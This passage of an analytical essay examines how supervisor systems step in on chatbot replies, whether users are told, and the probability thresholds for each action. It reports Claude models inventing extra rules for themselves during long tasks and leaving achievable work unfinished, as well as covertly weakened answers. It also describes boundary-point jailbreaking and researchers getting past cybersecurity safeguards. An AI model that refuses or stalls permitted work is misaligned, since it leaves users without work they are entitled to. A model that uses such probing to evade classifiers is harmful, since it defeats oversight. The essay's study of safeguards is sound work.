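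The real ratio would probably be worse. Harmless requests that the chatbot wrongly refuses are likely to look dangerous to the supervisor too, so it would restore fewer answers. It might also overturn many more correct refusals when users disguise harmful requests. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the chatbots refused 34 to 44 disguised requests that WildGuard had judged harmless and let through. A supervisor relying on WildGuard's verdict would have overturned all of those refusals.

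The supervisor therefore has to be better than the chatbot at recognising harm, and the two shouldn't tend to miss the same kinds of harm. It should also leave refusals in place in subjects where one mistake could be catastrophic. Elsewhere, the output check can screen the new answer before the user sees it. If that check detected 80% of harmful answers, at most about two of the nine wrongly overturned refusals would lead to harm. With a false positive rate of 2%, it would also block about 54 of the 2,700 restored answers.

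The extra wait is short for most people, because only refused requests need a second attempt and refusals tend to be brief. The man would wait for the refusal, the supervisor's decision and a new answer, which is probably quicker than rewording his question until the chatbot accepts it.

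## What the user is told

A supervisor can overturn a needless refusal without the user noticing. The man with the new prescription gets his answer, and not being told about the change does him no harm. But a supervisor can also weaken an answer without telling the person who relies on it. Anthropic did this for about two days in June 2026, until a backlash from AI researchers made it stop.

### What a notice can contain

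A developer can tell users that it has a policy of intervening. When it does intervene, for example by having a stronger model replace the health chatbot's draft about the blood pressure tablets, it can also tell them that it has done so and why, which model answered, and how to object.

| What the user learns | What the app might tell the woman | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | A second model checks our answers about medicines | Decide whether to use the app |
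| The intervention | We replaced this answer before you saw it | Know that the chatbot got something wrong |
| The model | A more capable model wrote this reply | Judge how far to rely on it |
| The reason | The first answer approved a double dose without asking which medicine you take | Supply the missing fact |
| How to object | Tell us if this is a mistake | Get the mistake corrected |

If the policy is published, people who dislike it can choose not to use the chatbot. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days to run the model's safety classifiers, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. Microsoft restricted the model internally because of this data retention. But the woman can't tell from a policy whether the supervisor changed tonight's answer.

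Explaining why the supervisor intervened helps harmless users most, because they can often clear up a misunderstanding in one sentence. It also helps people trying to get past the supervisor, especially if the explanation identifies the words that triggered the intervention. A broad category, such as "medication dose", reveals much less.

The notice may also reach only the company that built the app. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Claude Mythos 5, developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface receive a category and a reason when a classifier blocks a request. If the health app ran on Fable 5, the woman would see only what its developer chose to display.

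### Which actions users can notice

Users nearly always notice a block, because the reply is missing or stops halfway. They may still misunderstand it if the app presents it as a technical fault. The conversation can look ordinary after any of the other four actions, so users may not notice them.

| Action | What the user sees if there is no notice | What she may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | No change | Nobody else will read the conversation |
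| Block | A missing or unfinished reply | The app is broken |
| Rewrite | An ordinary reply | The chatbot wrote it |
| Guidance injection | An ordinary reply, perhaps in a new tone | The chatbot changed its approach by itself |
| Takeover | An ordinary reply, perhaps in a new voice | The same model is still answering |

Announcing every intervention would be a mistake. If ChatGPT had told the man in Florida that it had flagged his plan to kill his former girlfriend, he might have acted sooner or moved to another service. For flags, it makes more sense for the developer to tell users beforehand that people may read some conversations. The developer could also tell a user afterwards that a reviewer read a conversation and took no action, though some people would find this upsetting.

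Most guidance doesn't need a notice either. If the supervisor's note leads the chatbot to ask which tablet the woman takes, she can see the question and answer it. The case for a notice is much stronger when an intervention gives the user a weaker or less complete answer than she would have received without it, because she can't see what is missing. Telling users that the system has switched models only when they ask, as OpenAI did with its safety router, helps only those who already suspect a switch.

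### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its launch announcement listed three areas where a classifier would hand requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay published the next day, pointed out that the announcement left out a fourth area.

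That area was the development of frontier language models, and it appeared only in the system card. Examples included building the systems that train large models and designing the chips they run on. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this:

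- Prompt modification changes the text that the model works from. It is a form of guidance injection, used here to make the answer less useful.
- A steering vector changes the model's internal activations as it writes. In the simplest version, the system replaces the activations $h$ at some layer with $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength.
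- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest of the model alone. A service could switch those weights on only for flagged requests.

With either of the last two methods, a weakened copy of the same model in effect takes over responding to the user, under the same name.

Anthropic said it was worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky models without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect people who ignore the terms.

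Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect at least 30% of their requests ($0.03/0.1$). The true share is probably lower, since AI developers tend to be heavy users.

The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it centred on this one passage in a 319-page document. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

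The critics objected to the restriction and, separately, to its secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, was angry about losing access for his own work. But in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, though they could be frustrating. He described the hidden limits as the damaging part.

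Anthropic agreed to stop hiding the restriction but kept it in place. On June 10 it told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. It revised the system card on June 11. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of restriction altogether.

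Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says researchers discovered that Fable 5 was quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, but the original system card ruled out a switch to another model. Goldman's account, that people objected to what they had read in the system card, is more convincing. If Goldman is right, Anthropic's own disclosure exposed the policy, and without it outsiders might have taken months to suspect anything.

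### The case for hiding an intervention

The best argument for secrecy is that attackers can learn from a visible safeguard whether each attempt worked. The essay on the silent safeguards gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK's AI Security Institute. The attacker sends a prompt, checks whether the classifier flagged it, and uses the result to improve the next one. With enough repetitions, this method produced prompts that could get past Anthropic's classifiers on many different requests.

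If a classifier misses 20% of harmful requests, an attacker who tries ten independent wordings has about an 89% chance of getting at least one past it. To reduce that chance to 10%, the classifier could miss only about 1% of the wordings. The usual way to achieve this quickly is to flag anything that looks remotely similar to a harmful request, which also catches many more harmless ones.

If the safeguard is hidden, several of the ten wordings may still get through, but the attacker doesn't know which answers are good, so he has to test them. For advice on training a large model, this could mean an expensive training run that fails for reasons he can't identify. The developer can then use a narrower classifier, which misses more harmful requests but wrongly flags fewer harmless ones.

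This is why Anthropic expected more false positives once it made the safeguards visible. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. It had chosen hidden safeguards because they could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

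Anthropic hasn't published false positive rates for the two versions, so the size of the increase is unknown. One reader of the essay described a possible false positive. He asked the model to check and fix the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, and the request went to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that he wouldn't have noticed the switch if he hadn't been told, which suggests that users can't be relied on to detect a takeover themselves.

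Visible safeguards can fail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its cybersecurity safeguards, and in one case to write code that demonstrated an attack. A US export control directive followed on June 12, three days after the launch. But the company's account doesn't show that the notices helped the researchers find their method, so this is weak evidence for hiding the safeguards.

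A capable attacker may also learn to recognise a weakened answer. Another reader argued that a government-backed team would need only a few hours to work out the pattern, and could then treat a weak answer like a refusal. Someone replied that this would be hard for a team that had never seen the model at full strength. That is a reasonable point, but the team could compare answers from several accounts, or test the model on problems it had already solved. Secrecy is more likely to delay such a team than to stop it. An individual researcher with one account is much less likely to notice that answers have been weakened.

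The essay also discusses why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards, if hiding them works better. Fable 5 could pretend to search a program for weaknesses and report only trivial ones, and an attacker would struggle to tell whether it had found nothing serious. But hiding the safeguards this way would make false positives dangerous. A hospital's programmer who asked for the same search might conclude that her software was safe and put it into use.

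### The case against

Users can't report a safeguard's mistakes if they don't know it has acted. People complained about earlier Claude safeguards because they knew when a classifier had stopped them, and the essay argues that these complaints helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise. With a hidden safeguard, Anthropic loses that information and much of the pressure to improve. It could also widen the hidden safeguard's scope, and no one outside the company could tell the change from an ordinary drop in quality.

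Hidden mistakes can therefore do more harm than visible ones even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose each hidden mistake leads a researcher to waste two eight-hour days on bad advice, and each visible one takes five minutes of her time. Ten hidden mistakes would waste 160 hours, while a thousand visible ones would waste about 83.

Secrecy also makes every poor answer suspicious. Let $q$ be the share of a user's requests that the safeguard weakens, $a$ the chance of a poor answer normally, and $b$ the chance of one when the safeguard is active. The chance that the safeguard was active when she got a poor answer is

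$$\frac{qb}{qb+(1-q)a}.$$

Suppose that $a$ is 5% and $b$ is 60%. At Anthropic's overall rate of 0.03%, the safeguard would be active for only about 1 in 280 poor answers. For a researcher who has 30% of her requests weakened, it would be active for 84% of her poor answers. Most users would have no reason to worry, but nobody could tell which group they were in. The essay describes conversations with many of the writer's friends who work on AI safety. Almost none of them could tell whether their research would trigger the limits, and they were very reluctant to use Fable 5 as a result.

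Hidden interventions also undermine independent tests. In Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, while Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself. That switch is a likely reason for the gap. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen the lower score without knowing that another model had finished some of the trials.

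Visible fallbacks also cause trouble for testers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, the fallback rate was 100%. But when testers can see the fallbacks, they can at least exclude those results or report them separately.

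Anthropic publishes a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave, which includes helping as well as it can or making clear where it is falling short. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that hidden limits added after training can make the complete system fall short without telling the user, even if the training worked perfectly. A company could use the same methods to make a model less honest about a sensitive subject, or to make it favour one political party when talking to certain users. Governments could also press companies to do so. These are possibilities rather than accusations, but outsiders would find such changes hard to detect because very few users would need to be affected.

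Forethought, a research organisation, wants AI companies to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees could then report violations of the pledge as they would breaches of the company's rules for the model. Companies would also have to disclose any such interventions prominently, rather than in an obscure part of a system card. A separate proposal is for a "system spec" that describes how the whole product behaves, not just the model. Independent checks would come later, since outsiders can't easily verify a pledge.

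One compromise is to hide the notices from most users but show them to verified researchers, and have an independent auditor check what the safeguard affects. The essay includes this idea in a passage that Fable 5 generated when asked about the policy. The compromise would keep some of the protection against probing, but a harmless, unverified user still could not see or correct a mistake.

### The complaints of November 2026

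The hidden limits were in the news again in November, when users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. On November 27, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the limits from the original system card as if they still applied, although Anthropic had dropped them more than five months earlier.

The denials in the press come from posts on X by Edwin Arbus, who works on product and community communication at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), he said the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and that failing to tell users about the June limits had been a mistake. He blamed other complaints on excessive caution, because during a long task Claude can make up extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being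 useful.

*Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, gives some support to his explanation. It says the problem also appeared in Anthropic's own work and in Opus 5.5, which lacks the latest training changes. It also cites Anthropic's tests of the newer Mythos 5.2, which stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open-ended research tasks. In repeated coding tests, Mythos 5.2 left achievable work unfinished in 6% to 13% of sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changes to the instructions and surrounding software could reduce these early stops.

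This evidence makes deliberate sabotage less likely but doesn't explain each user's case. Arbus asked people to send the IDs of affected sessions so that Anthropic could investigate. He also suggested asking Claude to review the rules it had made up and drop any it no longer needed. Some users might have been slower to suspect sabotage if Anthropic hadn't secretly weakened answers in June.

Anthropic has also begun to limit some of these abilities through training. According to the Russian report, the changes in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 limit skills that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems, but aren't meant to affect ordinary programming or conventional machine-learning research. No supervisor steps in when a limit is trained into the model, so there is no intervention to tell the user about. Anthropic can only explain in advance which tasks the limit covers, and a user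 who gets a poor answer still can't tell whether the limit caused it.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty doesn't extend to telling the woman that a second model rewrote the reply. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring.

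Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring a proper notice. A hosting service must normally give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes her content, or suspends her account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement has to cover the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools, and how she can challenge the decision. But a hosting service is one that stores information provided by its users, so the article fits a social network that deletes a post much better than a chatbot that withholds its own draft. If it applies to a chatbot company at all, it most likely applies when the company suspends an account over a user's messages.

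California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, applies to chatbots that offer human-like conversation and can meet a user's social needs. Its exclusions include bots used only for customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which includes referring the user to crisis services, and publish its details on their website. The law doesn't require them to tell the user that a supervisor prompted the referral or that another model wrote the reply.

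## Matching the action to the level of suspicion

A supervisor is rarely certain whether a response is harmful. For example, it may estimate a 10% chance that advice about blood pressure tablets is dangerous. Whether it should step in depends on how bad the harm would be, how much of it the action would prevent, and how badly the action would affect someone who meant no harm.

### When acting is better than doing nothing

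Let $p$ be the probability that the case is harmful, $H$ the harm it would do, $e$ the share of that harm an action removes, and $c$ the cost of the action to a harmless user. If the supervisor does nothing, the expected loss is $pH$. If it acts, some harm remains and harmless users pay the cost, so the expected loss is

$$p(1-e)H+(1-p)c.$$

Acting is better when this is smaller than $pH$, which simplifies to

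$$p>\frac{c}{c+eH}.$$

The rule comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer derived it about fifty years ago to work out how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile, according to *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024). It never spread far beyond teaching, which Nixon and colleagues blame on the difficulty of putting a number on every downside.

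They suggest restating the rule as a ratio. If a response has probability $p$ of being harmful, acting is worthwhile only if it does at least $(1-p)/p$ times as much good in a harmful case as it does damage in a harmless one. At 10%, it has to do at least nine times as much good as damage. A developer who can't quantify the damage from a needless refusal may still be able to judge whether giving someone dangerous advice is at least nine times as bad.

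### Choosing between guidance and a block

Suppose that refusing a harmless user costs 1 and the harm is 10. Blocking removes 95% of the harm. Guidance removes 50% but costs a harmless user only 0.2. (These figures are invented.) Guidance becomes better than doing nothing at

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.5\times 10}\approx 3.8\%.$$

Blocking becomes better than doing nothing at 9.5%, but guidance is still the better choice there. To find where blocking overtakes it, the developer applies the same rule to the extra cost and extra benefit of a block:

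$$\frac{1-0.2}{(1-0.2)+(0.95-0.5)\times 10}\approx 15.1\%.$$

The supervisor should therefore do nothing when suspicion is below 3.8%, send guidance from 3.8% to 15.1%, and block above that. At 20% suspicion, four out of five blocks would affect harmless users, but the fifth would prevent enough harm to justify the other four.

The bands move a long way when the figures change.

| Figures | Guide from | Block from |
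|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| Minor harm ($H=1$) | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Severe harm ($H=100$) | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| A mistaken block costs 3 | 3.8% | 38.4% |
| Mistaken guidance costs 0.6 | Never | 9.5% |

When the potential harm is severe, a supervisor should block on very slight suspicion, roughly as Anthropic did with biology questions when it launched Fable 5. The higher penalty for a mistaken block could represent turning away someone in distress. In the last row, guidance carries a larger penalty than a block for each unit of harm it removes, so it is never the best choice.

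### Where rewriting, takeover and flagging fit

Suppose a rewrite removes 80% of the harm. A needless rewrite causes a harmless user a loss of 0.3 from waiting and missing detail. It also has a 1% chance of putting a harmful mistake into a good reply, which adds $0.01\times 10=0.1$. Rewriting would then be the best action when the probability of harm is between about 6% and 29%, with guidance better just below that range and blocking better above it. For severe harm, rewriting would never be best, because the expected harm from a new mistake grows with $H$. At $H=100$, a needless rewrite causes a loss of 1.3, more than a needless refusal, and rewriting a harmful reply still removes less harm than blocking it.

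Having another model take over also suits a medium level of suspicion. In the earlier fallback example, the weaker model gave a malicious user 70% less help, and a harmless user would still get an answer.

A human takeover may remove more harm than any model can, but it uses staff time whether or not the user was in danger. If that time counts as a loss of $k$, the threshold rises to $(c+k)/(c+eH)$. With $e=0.9$, $c=0.3$ and $k=2$, a counsellor should join only when suspicion reaches about 25%.

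Flagging leaves the reply unchanged, so a supervisor can flag a reply and still take any of the other four actions. In this way, flagging is more like a medical test than a treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an imperfect test splits a doctor's single threshold for treatment into two. Below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one, she treats without testing. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* adds that a further test is useful only if its result could change the decision.

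The same reasoning applies to a decision that can wait for a reviewer, such as whether to suspend an account. Suppose suspension is worthwhile when the chance that a case is serious is above 9.5%, and reviewers recognise 90% of serious cases and wrongly act on 2% of harmless ones. If reviews took no time, they would be worthwhile when that chance was between about 0.2% and 51%. Below that range, the chance would stay under 9.5% even if the reviewer thought the case serious. Above it, the chance would stay over 9.5% even if the reviewer dismissed the case, so the system might as well suspend the account immediately. Reviews do take time, so the real range is narrower, and it may narrow further if reviewers can't read every conversation that falls within it.

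### What an alarm from SHIELD justifies

SHIELD, which adds warnings to companion chatbots' replies, had a sensitivity of 59.4% and a false positive rate of 5.1% in its test. When an alarm goes off, the $p$ that the rule needs is the supervisor's precision. If 1% of conversations were harmful, SHIELD's precision would be

$$\frac{0.594\times 0.01}{0.594\times 0.01+0.051\times 0.99}\approx 11\%.$$

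The right response to the same alarm changes with it. This table uses the original bands.

| Harmful share of conversations | Precision | Best action after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9% (the test) | 63.3% | Block |
| 1% | 11% | Guide |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | Do nothing |

Blocking is justified if more than about 1.5% of conversations are harmful, and guidance if more than about 0.3% are. In the test, harm was so common that 5.9% of the conversations SHIELD let through were harmful. That is above the 3.8% threshold, so the supervisor should have guided those conversations too.

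Changing SHIELD's instructions didn't make its alarms more reliable. With the shortest version, it raised about half as many false alarms but also caught half as many harmful cases, so its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, stayed at 63.3%. The choice of chatbot made more difference. SHIELD wrongly flagged none of Claude Sonnet 4's harmless replies but 16% of those from Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. A developer should therefore measure precision on its own chatbot.

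SHIELD either intervenes or doesn't, so it can't send guidance when harm seems fairly likely and block when harm seems nearly certain. Ben-Zion and colleagues list the lack of confidence ratings as a limitation. They also tested SHIELD only on single exchanges, so the results don't show how it handles harm that builds up over several exchanges.

A bigger problem for the rule is that the test didn't measure $e$ for a warning. With a precision of 11% and a burden of 0.2 on harmless users, a warning would have to remove at least 17% of the harm to be worthwhile. It might not, because the harmful reply stays on the screen. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated conversation in which a chatbot gave a suicidal teenage girl crisis lines but validated her harmful beliefs in the same reply. The researchers concluded that the crisis lines didn't offset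 the validation.

### The five actions compared

| Action | When it takes effect | Harm it can prevent | Cost of a false alarm | New errors | Visible to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | After a person has read the case | Later harm only | A stranger reads a private chat | Reviewer misjudges the case | Usually not |
| Block | At once, for text not yet shown | Nearly all the harm in that text | No answer | A person in need gets turned away | Yes |
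| Rewrite | Before delivery, after a wait | Most, if the rewriter knows the right answer | A wait and perhaps lost detail | Invented or missing facts | Only with a label |
| Guidance injection | On this reply or the next | As much as the chatbot can act on | Small, unless the note stays | Chatbot misreads the note or applies it too widely | Usually not |
| Takeover | On this reply or all later ones | Depends on the replacement | A new voice, a wait or a weaker answer | Lost context, contradictions | With a label, or if a person joins |

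A supervisor can also combine actions, and the most useful pair is blocking and flagging. The block stops the response, and the flag lets a reviewer decide whether the user is likely to try again. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a similar combination for child sexual abuse material, in which the company blocks attempts to generate it and reports attempts to upload it.

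Two actions on the same reply can remove more harm than either alone, but their drawbacks for harmless users also add up. If guidance removes 50% of the harm and a rewrite removes 80% of what remains, together they remove 90%. That figure depends on the two actions failing for different reasons, which is unlikely for the woman with the tablets. If the supervisor doesn't know which medicine she takes, both its note and its rewrite will lack that fact.

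The same pair would be a bad choice for a suicidal man waiting for a counsellor, who needs guidance and a flag instead.

### Graded responses in practice

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a rough scale of responses. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, the system can add instructions to steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from answering. Patterns of violations can lead to a warning or, in severe cases, the loss of the account. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* similarly advises developers to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. Neither guide specifies what level of suspicion should trigger each step.

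*SRD-GUARD* (2026) gives exact thresholds. It scores the user's prompt and several rewordings of it for risk. It intercepts the request at a score of 6.0, the danger level, and passes the prompt unchanged if all versions score low, with a threshold of 3.0. Between these thresholds, it can send the chatbot the most dangerous-sounding rewording, presumably to make the user's intent clearer.

A risk score may measure severity rather than probability, though. *FlexGuard* (2026) produces a continuous score so that developers can adjust how strict to be. For violence, expressing an intent to hurt someone without mentioning a method is level 2, and asking for a complete guide is level 4. The levels' base scores range from 10 to 90. The levels mainly measure how serious a request is, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that $p$ is 70%. A developer needs separate estimates of how likely the harm is and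 how bad it would be.

The supervisor's action can also depend on whether a safe version of the task exists. If the whole task is harmful, the guard in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* instructs the agent to use no tools and explain why it can't comply, instead of requesting a revision.

The most detailed graded policies concern suicide. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, worked with clinicians on a protocol with three levels:

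- At the standard level, the chatbot responds with empathy and avoids unnecessary crisis messages.
- At the elevated level, it also asks directly whether the person is safe and encourages them to seek support.
- At the crisis level, it concentrates on immediate safety, crisis resources and contact with trusted people.

One study tested eight chatbots on social media posts about suicide and self-harm, with AI judges scoring the replies. Telling the chatbots that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but didn't reliably make their replies safer. Giving them a protocol for responding consistently reduced both risky replies and refusals. A supervisor's note should therefore include what to do as well as what it has detected. The study provides less evidence about the value of grading, because its labels gave every post from a given dataset the same level.

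*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervisor that works in stages. A small classifier reads each message in context, and a reasoning model checks any message the classifier flags. If the reasoning model confirms the risk, the supervisor gives the chatbot a protocol for responding. Psychologists rated the replies in 662 simulated conversations. The estimated chance of a proportionate response to risk rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat.

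If all the other responses count as failures, the supervisor removed 83% of one chatbot's failures and 69% of the other's, compared with 50% in the worked example. If guidance removed 70% of the harm, its band would run from 2.8% to 24%, and the supervisor would block far less often. But the psychologists rated the quality of the replies, not the harm prevented, and most of the researchers work for Sword Health, the company that built the system. The supervisor also wrongly flagged 15% of safe conversations. If 1% of conversations were risky, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct, which is enough to justify guidance but not a block.

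No published study appears to compare all five actions on the same conversations. Goel and colleagues and Areias and colleagues compared guidance with no guidance, and Zheng and colleagues compared ways of wording a reply. The test of JudiAct didn't separate the effects of its four options. Developers therefore have to estimate most values of $e$ and $c$ themselves.

### When the supervisor's probability is wrong

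The rule needs an accurate probability, and many guards are too confident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found overconfidence in six of nine older guards. Standard corrections may not fix this overconfidence. In one test on adversarial examples, the best of three corrections only reduced the average gap between the original Llama Guard's confidence and its accuracy from 69 to 59 percentage points.

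More recent guards are better but still imprecise. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average gap of about 14 points for Qwen3Guard and 9 points for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard. The guidance band in the worked example is only 11 points wide, so these errors could easily lead to the wrong action. Existing guards' scores also often jump from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase appears. A supervisor that relied on such a guard would go straight from doing nothing to blocking, and would rarely send guidance.

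A probability can also be wrong because it assumes too much harm. LLaDA-Guard's calculation treats harmful and harmless text as equally common. If such a guard reports a 90% chance of harm but only 1% of the chatbot's traffic is harmful, the true probability is closer to

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.99}\approx 8.3\%.$$

A supervisor that used the 90% would block the response, when guidance would have been the better choice.

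The developer can avoid some of these problems by trying different thresholds on labelled conversations and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) found that a threshold chosen this way did less harm than the theoretical one. When a false alarm was counted as more than 30 times as bad as a missed case, the best threshold was 1, which made the detector useless. Likewise, a supervisor can be so inaccurate that no score justifies an action that would be very harmful if taken by mistake.

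This method needs examples of harmful conversations, and the most serious kinds are rare. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one. The developer would have to add invented or previously flagged cases, and these may not resemble the ones the supervisor misses.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

The rule can miss a companion chatbot that slowly turns a lonely user against his friends if the supervisor applies it to one message at a time. Suppose the chance of harm starts at 1%, and each reply contains a weak sign that multiplies the odds by 1.2. Any one of these replies raises the probability only to about 1.2%, so a supervisor that judged each separately would never act. If it kept a running total, the probability would pass 3.8% at the eighth reply, when the supervisor would send guidance, and 15.1% at the sixteenth, when it would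 block. This assumes that every sign is new evidence, so a supervisor that counted the same hint repeatedly would raise its estimate too quickly.

Acting early can also improve later replies. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania. Concerning behaviour generally increased as the conversations went on. The researchers then replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer version and let the conversation continue.

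After a reply was rewritten, the chatbots' next five replies were less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, with no clear sign that the effect was fading. The average improvement was small, about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and AI models played the users and scored the replies. Still, a supervisor that counts only the harm in the current reply will underestimate the benefit of rewriting it.

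### Users who react to the action

The worked example assumes that a block removes 95% of the harm, but a blocked user may rephrase the request or go to another chatbot. If that reduced the figure to 60%, blocking would become better than guidance only at a suspicion level of 44%, instead of 15.1%. Someone who learned the thresholds could also word requests to score just below 15.1%. Requests in that range would then be more dangerous than their scores indicate, and the developer would have to recalibrate the supervisor. Repeated attempts are evidence of harmful intent, but harmless users retry too, so a flag is a better response than an automatic ban.

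The rule treats an action's benefits and drawbacks as the same at every level of suspicion. *The threshold model revisited* examines the problem that arises in medicine when they aren't. People in danger also react to the action a supervisor chooses. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people to rank six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources. People were divided over immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

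People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked crisis resources and handovers 1.3 places higher, on average, than responses that kept the conversation going. Among those with two or more signs of risk, the difference was only 0.07 places. These survey rankings can't show what people would do in a crisis, but the person may stop typing after a handover, so it may help least when the supervisor is most confident that it is needed. Some people may also hide how they feel if they expect a handover, which would leave the supervisor with less evidence. Asking the person before bringing in a counsellor would reduce both risks.
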